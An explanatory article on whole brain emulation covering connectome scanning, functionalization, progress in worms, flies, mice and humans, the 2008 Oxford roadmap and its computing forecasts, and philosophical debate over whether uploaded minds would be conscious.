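# Brain emulation advocacy and the AI safety case for funding it

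## What whole brain emulation means and how far it has come

Whole brain emulation (WBE) is a proposal to copy a particular brain into software closely enough that the software behaves as the brain would, and for the same reasons. Researchers would scan a brain, work out how its parts respond to one another, and run the resulting model on a computer. Many neuroscientists want such models to study cognition and disease without experimenting on living tissue. Some advocates hope to transfer a person's memories and personality to a machine, and others argue that emulated human minds would be a safer kind of advanced artificial intelligence than the systems companies now train. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain. The most complete attempts have been on a worm with about 300 neurons and a fruit fly with about 140,000, while a human brain has about 86 billion.

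*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the fullest recent account of the science. Its five authors spent over a year interviewing experts, reading the literature and compiling datasets on five species. They scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and no model scored highly on all ten. Two of the five have built models that the report covers: Philip Shiu for the fruit fly and Anton Arkhipov for the mouse. Shiu also holds shares in Eon Systems, a brain emulation start-up, and the five write that they hope to draw new people into the field. These are reasons to treat their forecasts with some caution, though their counts of neurons recorded and tissue mapped rest on published experiments.

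### Emulation, simulation and wiring maps

Zanichelli and colleagues take their central distinction, between simulation and emulation, from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford. A *simulation* can use any mechanism that gives the same outputs as the original system from the same starting state and inputs. An *emulation* gives the same outputs by running the same internal chain of causes, at a chosen level of detail. The roadmap ranked the possible levels from coarse to fine. A modeller may copy how neurons signal to one another and leave out individual molecules, but only experiments can show whether that is enough.

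A large language model, the kind of AI that writes text by predicting the next word, is a simulation in this sense. A model trained on a woman's diary may reproduce her style and opinions very well. If a friend asks it about a childhood event that she never wrote down, it will most likely make up a plausible answer, whereas an emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain behind it, so many different brains could have produced the same pages. Writing a convincing letter in her voice doesn't require reproducing the brain's mechanism, but predicting how she would act in a situation the diary doesn't cover probably does.

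The online edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets minimum requirements for calling a model a brain emulation. The model must include nearly all the neurons, accurate wiring down to the synapse, a variety of cell types, and a time step fine enough for spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which most neurons signal. It can represent each neuron as a point with no internal shape. A model that meets these requirements can still be a poor emulation, because faithfulness is measured separately, by how closely the model's predictions match the living animal. Zanichelli and colleagues also tightened their definition of "whole", from 90% of a brain's neurons to 95% of the neurons across 95% of its volume.

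A *connectome* is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. An emulation needs a connectome, but the map doesn't record the neurons' activity or all the ways they affect one another. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Randi and colleagues (2023) used light to switch on single neurons in living worms and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells with which they share no synapse. Sceptics point out that biologists have had the worm's connectome since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm, as Schons acknowledges in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), an introduction for lay readers.

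### Scanning

To map a connectome, a scan should have three-dimensional pixels 10 to 20 nanometres on a side (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), because the gap at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres across and the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. No current method comes near that resolution in a whole living brain. Functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen from outside the skull, averages over tens of thousands of neurons in each cubic millimetre. Light microscopes can pick out single cells in a living mouse's brain, but only in the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres, because tissue scatters light.

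Researchers therefore work on dead tissue. They fix the brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image every section. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from section to section. The procedure destroys the brain, so researchers have to record any activity first, while the animal is alive.

Nearly every connectome so far has come from electron microscopy. Electron microscopes resolve the finest fibres, but their images show very little of the chemistry that helps determine how strongly one neuron affects the next, such as which transmitter a neuron releases or which receptors are on the far side of the synapse. The tracing software also sometimes splits one neuron in two or merges two into one, and people have to find and correct these mistakes. Schons estimates that checking takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours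 or more for a complex mouse neuron, which makes this step far more expensive than the imaging.

Expansion microscopy uses a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. Light microscopes normally cannot separate points closer than about 250 nanometres, so researchers embed the tissue in a gel and make the gel swell, which moves the structures far enough apart to resolve synapses. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) expanded mouse cortex about sixteenfold, reached an effective resolution of about 20 nanometres in the plane of the image, and scanned roughly a million cubic micrometres in six and a half hours. Because the method uses light, researchers can also attach coloured labels to chosen proteins. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins, which act as a barcode that lets software match two fragments of the same cell across a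 gap. In mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than tracing with a single colour. Swelling the tissue destroys the brain, as slicing does, and the volumes scanned are still small. A million cubic micrometres is a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain fills more than 400 cubic millimetres.

### Functionalization and the update rules

*Functionalization* means working out, from scans and experiments, the rules by which each neuron and synapse responds and changes. Modellers can take a first step by reading the rules off the wiring. In the fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, the influence of neuron *j* on neuron *i* is in effect

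$$w_{ij} = W \cdot s_j \cdot n_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, $s_j$ is +1 if neuron *j*'s transmitter excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and $W$ is a single number for the entire brain. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, leaks some of the charge away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The team had only $W$ to fit.

At the other extreme, a model of one neuron that tracks its branches and ion channels can have 50,000 free parameters, according to Schons. Recording brain activity is not enough to determine their values, because many different settings produce the same activity. To tell the settings apart, experimenters have to stimulate or silence a neuron and measure what changes elsewhere. They can hope to do this systematically in a worm, but they cannot reach most of the cells in a mouse or a human. The plan is therefore to learn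 in small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules predict its behaviour, and to apply this to brains that researchers can only scan. Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

Functionalization has to supply several kinds of rules, including *update rules*, which describe how neurons and synapses change over minutes to days. Learning and memory depend on these changes. Spikes last about a millisecond, while synapses undergo lasting changes over minutes and nerve fibres remodel themselves over days or weeks. A model that fixes every synapse at its scanned strength can therefore send signals along roughly the right routes for a while, and can make a simulated worm crawl. Even then the match is approximate, because some synapses briefly weaken or strengthen within seconds. The longer the simulation runs, the further it diverges from the real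 brain, which keeps changing.

Nothing that happens to a model with fixed synapses leaves a lasting trace once the neural activity has died down. A living worm learns to approach a smell that comes with food, but a model worm with fixed synapses would respond to the hundredth exposure much as it did to the first. An emulated person built this way might remember her childhood but forget each new conversation soon after it ended.

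The minimum standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set in the online edition does not require synapses to change, so a model could count as a minimal emulation without being able to learn. Schons's guide uses a stricter standard, which requires the full growth and pruning of connections, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. Data for this standard are scarce because researchers cannot yet reliably track how the wiring of a living brain changes over time.

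### Worm, fish, fly, mouse and human

The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons, describe the field in late 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once, cell by cell | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about 50% | Complete; first in 1986, about ten datasets since |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% | Whole-brain scan in 2022; correction of the tracing continues |
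| Fruit fly, adult | about 140,000 | about 1% | Complete; female brain in 2024, male brain and nerve cord in 2025 |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1–2% | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | a few hundred cells | One cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain |

John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues spent about fifteen years tracing the worm's map by hand. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, used the map to build a neural model that drives a simulated body, though the body sent no signals back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, adds this feedback. The simulated worm senses a chemical, its neurons drive 96 muscles, the movement changes what it senses next, and it zigzags towards the source much as real worms do. The model covers 136 neurons, fewer than half of the animal's.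 The team checked five of them against electrical recordings, derived settings for the others by grouping neurons with similar functions, and then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. This last step weakens the case for calling BAAIWorm an emulation, since other synaptic settings might have fitted the activity equally well. The model also reproduces only one kind of behaviour.

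Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so a microscope can record most of the brain at once. ZAPBench, a public benchmark that Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, contains two hours of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a single fish as it reacted to moving patterns and changes of light. Researchers compete to predict what the neurons will do next, and so far their models do better one step ahead than over longer stretches. The microscope took about one frame per second, roughly a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. The dataset should become more useful when the wiring of the same fish is available, because researchers very rarely have both wiring and activity data from one animal.

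The best evidence that a wiring map can predict much about neural activity comes from the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. They set the model's one adjustable number, $W$, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing cells produced about 80% of the maximum firing in a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. They then compared the model with experiments, many on flies in which they had activated or silenced particular neurons, and 91% of 164 predictions held. That is impressive for such a simple model, but the tests concerned feeding and antennal grooming, two well-studied circuits in an animal with over 100 distinguishable behavioural states. The model neurons are silent until stimulated, and the model omits direct electrical contacts between cells, most chemical modulation and the body. For the fly's visual system, Lappalainen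 and colleagues (2024) instead kept the mapped connections and trained the unknown settings on film clips until the network could detect motion. Its cells came to respond to light, dark and direction in ways that physiologists already knew from real flies.

No one has a complete connectome of a mouse. The largest dense map, from the American MICrONS consortium, contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but by January 2025 people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 of its axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Current projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain. Models of the mouse brain therefore rely on statistical guesses about which neurons connect to each other. In 2020 a group at the Allen Institute modelled a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and 179,000 simpler ones around them, and tuned the connections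 until the model's firing resembled recordings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no foreseeable technology could record all the neurons in a mouse brain at once.

Simulations of the human brain have grown in size much faster than in accuracy. Jianfeng Feng, a mathematician at Fudan University in Shanghai, led a team that simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,012 graphics processors, using an MRI scan of his own brain to guide how they were connected. Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The team converted the model's spikes into the signal an MRI scanner would pick up, compared it with Feng's real scans, and found a moderate correlation. MRI cannot resolve individual neurons or synapses, so the model matches Feng's brain in size but has very little of its particular wiring.

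In a May 2026 article, the Allen Institute, where Arkhipov works, reported estimates that full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly are three to eight years away, and that a full human emulation is a few decades away. The article doesn't show how these estimates were derived, so they are best read as the opinion of people close to the work.

### Data as the bottleneck

The State of Brain Emulation Report's three-page summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), concludes that a lack of good experimental data is a bigger barrier to better models than hardware or algorithms. The fly's wiring is known, for example, and a modern laptop can run a network of its size, but experimenters have recorded only about 1% of its neurons at once with single-cell resolution. For the worm, Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on recordings from 284 animals and could predict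 activity for up to about 20 seconds. Doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57, and from that trend Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that forecasting around two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Existing data is also hard to obtain. In private consultations for the report, experts guessed that less than 5% of it is public.

The same authors qualify this conclusion for mammals. A model on the scale of a mouse or human brain strains computer memory and the links between processors, which is why Feng's ran 120 times slower than real time. Faster machines would have sped up his simulation but not made its wiring more like his own brain's, so the lack of data is still the bigger problem.

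Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work in neuroscience, hardware and software is included, though they admit the numbers are hard to pin down. They infer that a single newcomer or funder could make an outsized difference, but people recruiting for the field would be expected to argue this anyway.

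A few organisations were promoting emulation for their own reasons long before the 2025 report. The Carboncopies Foundation wants minds that can run on something other than a biological brain. The Brain Preservation Foundation wants a proven way to preserve a brain's fine structure after death, in case later generations can read it, and the start-up Nectome wants to offer this as a service. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, wants emulation, or cheaper approximations to it, to arrive in time to make advanced AI safer.

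## The 2007 Oxford workshop and the 2008 roadmap

The Future of Humanity Institute, a university research centre directed by Bostrom, hosted a workshop in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Randal Koene, who later co-founded Carboncopies, and Kenneth Hayworth, who later became president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, both attended. The workshop led to a roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which combined a paper circulated among the participants with their own additions. Sandberg and Bostrom described it as a first draft, but it supplied much of the vocabulary that people in the field still use.

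Until then the idea had belonged mostly to fiction and philosophy. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a computer stores the minds of a city's citizens and loads them into new bodies. The philosophers Derek Parfit and John Searle used copied or gradually replaced brains in thought experiments. A few people had treated it as a technical problem. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle wrote a report on how to trace the brain's wiring with electron microscopes and image-analysis software, and predicted that a complete analysis of a human brain was only a few decades away.

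According to the Oxford Martin School's announcement, *Workshop* (2007), the organisers invited experts in computational neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and neurobiology to discuss the problems and milestones on the way to a feasible emulation. The thirteen participants included Merkle; Robert Freitas, who works on medical nanotechnology; John Fiala, who knew the electron microscopy of synapses; and Bruce McCormick, who had worked on a microscope that images brain tissue while its own diamond knife slices it. The economist Robin Hanson and several Oxford philosophers also took part.

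The organisers deliberately kept social and economic effects off the agenda, along with ethics, personal identity and the theory of mind. Sandberg and Bostrom explain that such discussions would go better once people understood the brain better, and that the workshop was meant to advance that understanding. The omitted subjects had attracted some of the participants. When the roadmap came out, Hanson wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he thought emulation was the most likely route to artificial intelligence. He had been writing about the economics of copyable minds since 1994.

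Leaving these subjects out made the remaining question easier to test. Sandberg and Bostrom adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that doesn't exist yet should list its untested assumptions and propose experiments to check them. They also thought emulation had an advantage over artificial intelligence as a research goal because its endpoint was fairly clear. A researcher can compare an emulation with the brain it copies, whereas in 2008 nobody had an agreed measure of how far away human-level AI was.

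### Eleven levels of detail

Anyone emulating a brain first has to decide how much of its detail to copy. Fiala proposed a scale for this at the workshop, and Sandberg and Bostrom adapted it into eleven levels, from the most abstract to the most detailed.

At level 1 the model contains modules that process information and nothing resembling a neuron. Level 2 has brain regions and the connections between them, in the layout common to the species. Level 3 represents populations of neurons by their average activity. Level 4 introduces individual spiking neurons, with synapses whose state changes. Level 5, electrophysiology, divides each neuron into small compartments and tracks the voltage, ion channels and currents in each. Level 6 adds the concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules. Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, the states of protein complexes and the positions of those complexes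 inside the cell. Level 10 follows single molecules, and level 11 includes the quantum interactions in and between them.

Modelling a brain at level 1 requires a theory of how the mind works, and anyone who had one could build an intelligent machine without copying anyone's brain. Modelling at level 10 requires only the physics of molecules, which scientists understand fairly well, but it needs an enormous amount of data and computing power. Emulation is appealing because of the levels in between, where researchers would need to know how each kind of part responds to its neighbours but not how the parts together produce thought.

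In an informal poll, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two people hoped that a coarser model would do. Two others suspected that an emulation would need some elements from level 8 or 9, at least at first, though most of a mature emulation might run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing individual differences between brains, and that a full account of the computing done by ion channels and proteins would probably take level 6 or finer detail. The participants agreed that this much detail called for scans with a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Their answers were the hunches of a small group, several of whom were not neuroscientists, and most later estimates of cost and timing have depended on the level assumed.

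### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom separately listed criteria for judging the result. The list starts with a *parts list*, an inventory of every kind of component at a given scale with its properties and interactions, and a *complete scan* of one brain. Combining them gives a *brain database*, in which every object in the scan has a matching object in the software. The first actual emulation on the list is a *functional brain emulation*, which runs the database and produces brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of sleep or the patterns of wakefulness. A *species-generic emulation* shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species. An *individual emulation* keeps most of the memories and skills of the original brain, so someone who knew the animal should be able to recognise it.

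The last three criteria concern people. A *social role-fit emulation* could hold down a human job and, at the limit, pass for the original among acquaintances. A *mind emulation* would have conscious experiences of the same kind as the original person's. A *personal identity emulation* would be a continuation of the original person, who would have reason to care about its future as their own. Sandberg and Bostrom included these for completeness and set them aside. They didn't claim that an individual emulation would automatically be conscious or be the same person as the original.

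By these criteria, the fruit fly model of Shiu and colleagues falls short of a functional emulation, because its neurons are silent at rest and so never produce even a generic waking state. A rather poor copy could meet the standard for an individual emulation, which requires only that its activity resemble the original brain more than it resembles any other brain.

### The assumptions

The other assumptions depend on *scale separation*, which means that at some level of detail, larger-scale events no longer depend on the particulars of smaller-scale ones, so a modeller can replace those particulars with a summary. Computers have this property, so a programmer can work with bits and ignore electrons, but turbulent fluids lack it, and an accurate simulation of them must include the small eddies. Whether the brain has it is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which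 stimulating a single neuron could influence a sensory decision, so small disturbances do sometimes grow. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable level of detail exists.

Two further assumptions concern tractability. *Component tractability* means that scientists can understand the parts at the chosen level well enough to simulate them accurately, which amounts to assuming that functionalization will succeed. *Simulation tractability* means that a computer someone could build can run the model. *Computability*, a more basic condition, means that either a digital computer can in principle calculate what the brain does, or the parts it can't calculate make no difference to behaviour.

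*Brain-centredness* is the assumption that an emulation needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. Neurons in the spinal cord learn too, and networks there help control standing and stepping. An emulated person whose scan stopped at the neck might have to adapt to a generic spinal cord and spend months of subjective time almost paralysed. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that including the spinal cord would add very little to the scan, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

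They also rated how likely an emulation is to need each of thirteen possible complications. They thought it very likely to need neuromodulators and ion channels that nobody had yet discovered, and very unlikely to need quantum computation. They rated *volume transmission*, in which a chemical spreads through the fluid between cells and acts at a distance, as only "somewhat likely". That rating now looks too low, at least for worms, given the signalling outside synapses that Randi and colleagues found. To include volume transmission, a model needs the geometry of the gaps between cells and rules for how each chemical diffuses.

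### Computing demands and projected dates

To estimate the computing power needed, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things to simulate, the arithmetic each one needs per time step, and the number of steps per second. For a spiking network (level 4) they assumed $10^{11}$ neurons with about $10^4$ synapses each, or $10^{15}$ synapses. Each synapse takes about 10 operations per step. The model takes one step per millisecond, or 1,000 for each second of brain time:

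$$10^{15} \times 10 \times 10^{3} = 10^{19}\ \text{operations per second}$$

Their table gives $10^{18}$ for this level, a tenth of the product of their factors. The factors for levels 5 and 6 do multiply to the printed totals. At level 5, for example, $10^{15}$ compartments at 1,000 operations per step and 10,000 steps per second come to $10^{22}$ operations per second.

| Level | What the model tracks | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second, as printed | Date from ordinary computer prices | Date from supercomputer trend |
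|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | $10^{15}$ synapses | 8,000 | $10^{18}$ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5, electrophysiology | $10^{15}$ compartments | 10,000 | $10^{22}$ | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6, metabolome | $10^{18}$ concentrations | 1,000,000 | $10^{25}$ | 2087 | 2044 |

The dates mark the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough processing power to run one human brain in real time, if past trends continued. Computing power per dollar had been growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. A project with $1 billion could start about 19 years earlier at the first rate, or 11 years earlier at the second. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one to two decades before that.

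The supercomputer dates have a second flaw. They start from Roadrunner, a machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory that reached $10^{15}$ operations per second in May 2008. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom put its price at about $100 million. The dates therefore apply to a $100 million machine, and the dates for a $1 million machine should be about seven years later.

The trend was somewhat optimistic even for the most expensive machines. In 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first computer on the Top500 ranking to reach $10^{18}$ operations per second, three years after the projected date. It cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The thousandfold gain since Roadrunner took 14 years instead of 11. At that pace the largest machines would reach the level 5 requirement around 2041 rather than 2033, which is still before mid-century. Brain models also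 run more slowly than a computer's raw speed suggests, as the Fudan University simulation showed.

The roadmap was less accurate about what would hold the field back. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the main constraints to be computing power and money for large scanning facilities. They saw no obstacle in 2008 to *attempting* to emulate an invertebrate, and estimated that available computers could already handle a honey bee. But in October 2021 a post on the forum LessWrong about a worm with 302 neurons was titled *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years*, and the BAAIWorm model of 2024 is still only partial. The supercomputer trend put a spiking model of a mouse brain, which has about a thousandth of a human's synapses, within reach in 2008, but researchers have still mapped only a small fraction of a mouse's brain. Computing power fell a few years behind schedule,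 and the data needed to build the models fell much further behind.

Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw why this might happen. Computers improve because gamers, businesses and other scientists pay for them, but few people outside emulation need to handle and scan whole brains, measure function from images or identify every type of cell automatically. They singled out these areas as the most in need of support and the hardest to forecast.

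### A forecast with a median of 2064

Six years after the roadmap Sandberg tried to combine its uncertainties into one forecast. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used a method that draws each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats the process many times. In each run, emulation arrives when computing power, scanning and neuroscience are all ready:

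$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max\,(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

For the hardware date, the program picks a level of detail near electrophysiology, following the workshop's poll, looks up the computing power it requires, and picks a budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then fits an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off to historical data on computing performance, to find when that budget would buy enough power. Serious work on scanning begins at a random moment in the next 30 years and takes about a decade, with a standard deviation of ten years. Neuroscience starts at the same moment, but Sandberg gave it a standard deviation of 30 years because he had no comparable project to help him estimate how long it takes to turn a scan into a working model.

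After 100,000 runs, the median date was 2064. A quarter of the dates fell before 2053 and a quarter after 2080, and the chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. Including those runs puts the date by which emulation has an even chance of existing somewhere between 2064 and 2080. All the runs also assume that the scan can be turned into a model, and Sandberg didn't try to estimate how likely that is.

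The result is sensitive to the choice of data. An earlier version of the model, using a different history of computer prices, had a median of 2059, but in 51% of its runs hardware never became good enough. Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that it was very implausible that the cost of computing would soon stop falling for ever, at a level far above the running cost of a biological brain. When the third version was tested with a plain exponential curve, which has no floor, the median moved later, to 2115, because a single exponential fitted to the whole record misses the faster progress after 2000.

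Sandberg also counted how often each of the three requirements arrived last. With the newer data, hardware was last in 56% of runs and neuroscience in 35%; with the older data, neuroscience was last in 51% and hardware in 32%. If hardware comes last, people will see emulated insects and mice long before an emulated human, and will have time to prepare. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could come after decades of apparent failure, when there is already enough spare computing power to run many copies at once. Since 2014 the field has looked more like the neuroscience case.

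Sandberg advised readers to be very skeptical of the dates, since the program mostly combines his own guesses. Other estimates from the period are about as wide. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013) examined whether emulation could come by 2063 and named the development of tiny probes that could gather data inside a living brain as one of the two most uncertain factors. In 2019 Koene said he would be extremely surprised to see emulation within 20 years, and equally surprised if it took more than 100.

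### The 2019 review

By 2019 parts of the roadmap were out of date. In June of that year the Carboncopies Foundation held an online workshop with some of the original participants and some newer researchers. In its *Oxford Roadmap Review* (2019), the foundation announced the workshop as the first step towards a revised roadmap, which it planned to write with the Future of Humanity Institute.

In *Where We Go From Here*, Koene (2019) separated the problems that had become engineering from those that were still science. He explained that connectome imaging was becoming an engineering problem because multibeam electron microscopes were multiplying the volume of tissue a laboratory could scan. After Hayworth's presentation, he also counted brain preservation as engineering, and even called it scientifically solved. Recording from very many places in a living brain was still a scientific problem.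 Koene acknowledged that the 2008 roadmap had covered this only briefly, although researchers need such recordings to find out how the brain's components behave.

Koene was also unsure how to get from a map to a working model. His best example of the whole process was a prosthesis that researchers at the University of Southern California were developing for the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. They combined its known structure with recordings from an individual patient to model that patient's brain function. Koene called the results preliminary but promising, and noted that the team had chosen a region with an unusually simple structure.

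For a second workshop that September, he asked participants to imagine that it was 2030 and they had a complete and accurate map of a fruit fly's brain, and to say what they would do next and how they would know whether they had succeeded. Researchers have had the fly's wiring since 2024, and both questions are still open. A third workshop, the Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* (2019), discussed consciousness, which the Oxford meeting had excluded. Most participants in the review wanted emulation to succeed, so it was a better guide to technical progress than to whether the project made sense. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024, and Zanichelli and colleagues published the fullest update of the 2008 survey a year later.

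### Which level is enough

The main scientific objection to the roadmap is that nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide to a later book by Bostrom, the physicist Richard Jones argues that an emulation would have to simulate molecules and is therefore infeasible. The roadmap estimates that following single molecules (level 10) would take about $10^{43}$ operations per second, which even supercomputers would not reach until 2111 on its projection. Sandberg's 2014 model suggests that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires detail much below the level of proteins.

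Other critics doubted that any amount of detail would be enough. Conscious Entities, a blog on the philosophy of mind, reviewed the roadmap favourably in 2008 but questioned whether what the brain does is computable. Its author argued that people can often see that a process will never end without following it through, and that they may grasp meanings in a similar way, which no computer program could reproduce. He admitted that he couldn't make the case rigorous. Sandberg and Bostrom had already partly answered it, arguing that a brain could outdo a digital computer in principle only by using quantities of unlimited precision, and that its components are too noisy for that. Two more critiques appeared on another blog in 2010. Sandberg called them worthy of a reply, but according to the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, he had not written one.

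Sandberg and Bostrom slightly relaxed the requirement for detail. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies of a brain that start out almost identical will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore required only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done, given the same noise. If a model's errors are smaller than the noise in the tissue, the difference shouldn't matter.

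The roadmap left the choice of level to experiment. Researchers would model a small, well-understood piece of nervous system, such as the retina, at the finest resolution possible, then simplify the model step by step until its behaviour changed noticeably. If a coarse model still did the same job as the tissue, scale separation would hold for that piece at that level or a more abstract one. This is a good answer to the charge that the idea is untestable, but it doesn't show that the participants' guess of levels 4 to 6 is correct. A level that works for the retina might also fail in a part of the brain that stores memories.

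Research on the fruit fly has since come close to a first result. The neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model have less detail than level 4 allows, but most of its predictions about feeding and grooming held, so much of the chemistry may be unnecessary for modeling those two circuits. The model can't show how much detail learning requires, because its synapses never change. Sandberg and Bostrom had also proposed a way to test that, by training a snail or an insect, scanning its brain, and checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. Nobody has been able to run this test yet because there is no faithful emulation of any animal.

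## Carboncopies and the idea of substrate-independent minds

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap covered how to emulate a brain but not why anyone would want to. Carboncopies, the foundation that Koene co-founded, aimed to create a *substrate-independent mind*, meaning a mind whose functions could run on a material other than the biological brain. Carboncopies' *What are Substrate-Independent Minds (SIM)?* compares such a mind to platform-independent code, which programmers can compile and run on many kinds of computer. The mind would give the same results on each material, including the brain.

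"Substrate-independent minds" refers to a goal, and whole brain emulation is the route to it that stays closest to current neuroscience. "Mind uploading" usually means transferring a particular mind out of a particular brain. Carboncopies avoids "uploading" where it can, because some people use it to mean only storing the data and others to mean running it.

The comparison with code assumes that the mind's functions can be cleanly separated from the cells that carry them out. Whether they can is the roadmap's open question of scale separation. "Independent" is also a stronger word than the goal requires. *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, a philosophy paper, calls a property substrate independent only if anything could realise it, and substrate flexible if several materials could but others couldn't. Carboncopies needs only substrate flexibility, and in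 practice one suitable kind of computer would be enough.

### Three claims in one phrase

People who talk about substrate-independent minds often conflate three claims: that mental functions such as memory and reasoning can run on another material, that the result would be conscious, and that it would be the same person as the original. An emulation of a woman might accurately recall her childhood without being conscious. It might also be conscious but be a new person who has her memories.

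To support the claim about functions, Carboncopies relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which it summarises as saying that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, can compute everything that is computable. It adds that mental processes arise from biophysical processes that classical physics describes well enough and that a computer can calculate, so a different machine could do what the brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose has objected that human understanding goes beyond any algorithm. The foundation replies that nobody has yet demonstrated a mental phenomenon that can't be explained mechanistically. This reply is fair, but it leaves open how much detail a model needs. The thesis is about which functions machines can compute, so it can't settle whether the machine would feel anything or who it would be.

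Carboncopies tends to combine claims that Sandberg and Bostrom kept separate. In its December 2025 newsletter, Carboncopies (2025) said that accurately reconstructing a brain's structure and function is enough, in principle, to reproduce both the person's mind and their subjective sense of being.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Philosophers test these claims with imaginary cases. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with electronic devices. Each device receives and sends the same signals as the neuron it replaces and changes with experience in the same way. The remaining neurons are unaffected, so she talks and acts as before, even when no biological neurons are left. The case assumes that another material can carry out the functions of neurons, so it can't be evidence for that claim, but it's useful for thinking about consciousness and identity.

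Searle imagined that a patient's experience might shrink as the implants spread while her behaviour stayed the same. He held that brain tissue has causal powers that produce consciousness, and that copying its inputs and outputs need not copy those powers, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't make anything wet.

The philosopher David Chalmers, who named the "hard problem" of why physical processes give rise to experience, used the same case to argue the opposite. If consciousness vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between full experience and none. If it faded, at some stage the woman would have only a dim impression of pink while sincerely insisting that she saw bright red. She couldn't notice the change, because noticing it would alter her thoughts and therefore her neurons' signals, which by assumption stay the same. Chalmers found it implausible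 that someone whose reasoning was intact could be so wrong about her own experience, and concluded that her consciousness would most likely persist.

The argument makes fading consciousness look strange without proving it impossible. It also applies more directly to implants than to software. Each implant is a separate device in the old neuron's place, while a computer running an emulation may use the same processor to update thousands of neurons in turn. Under Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, so a woman with implants could be conscious while a program that calculates the same signals might not be.

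Koene's own account, called Transparent Anthropic Coordinate Transformation, draws on a journal club on consciousness that Carboncopies ran in 2025. It holds that a first-person point of view necessarily arises in any system with three features: a consciously accessible model of the world, a model of itself within it, and links that relate everything else to the self-model. Carboncopies concludes that a faithful emulation could not be a *philosophical zombie*, a being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. The model might explain why a system would describe the world from a central point of view, but it is too weak to support the conclusion about zombies. The phrase "consciously accessible" assumes part of what needs explaining, and Carboncopies concedes that the model doesn't account for the character of particular sensations.

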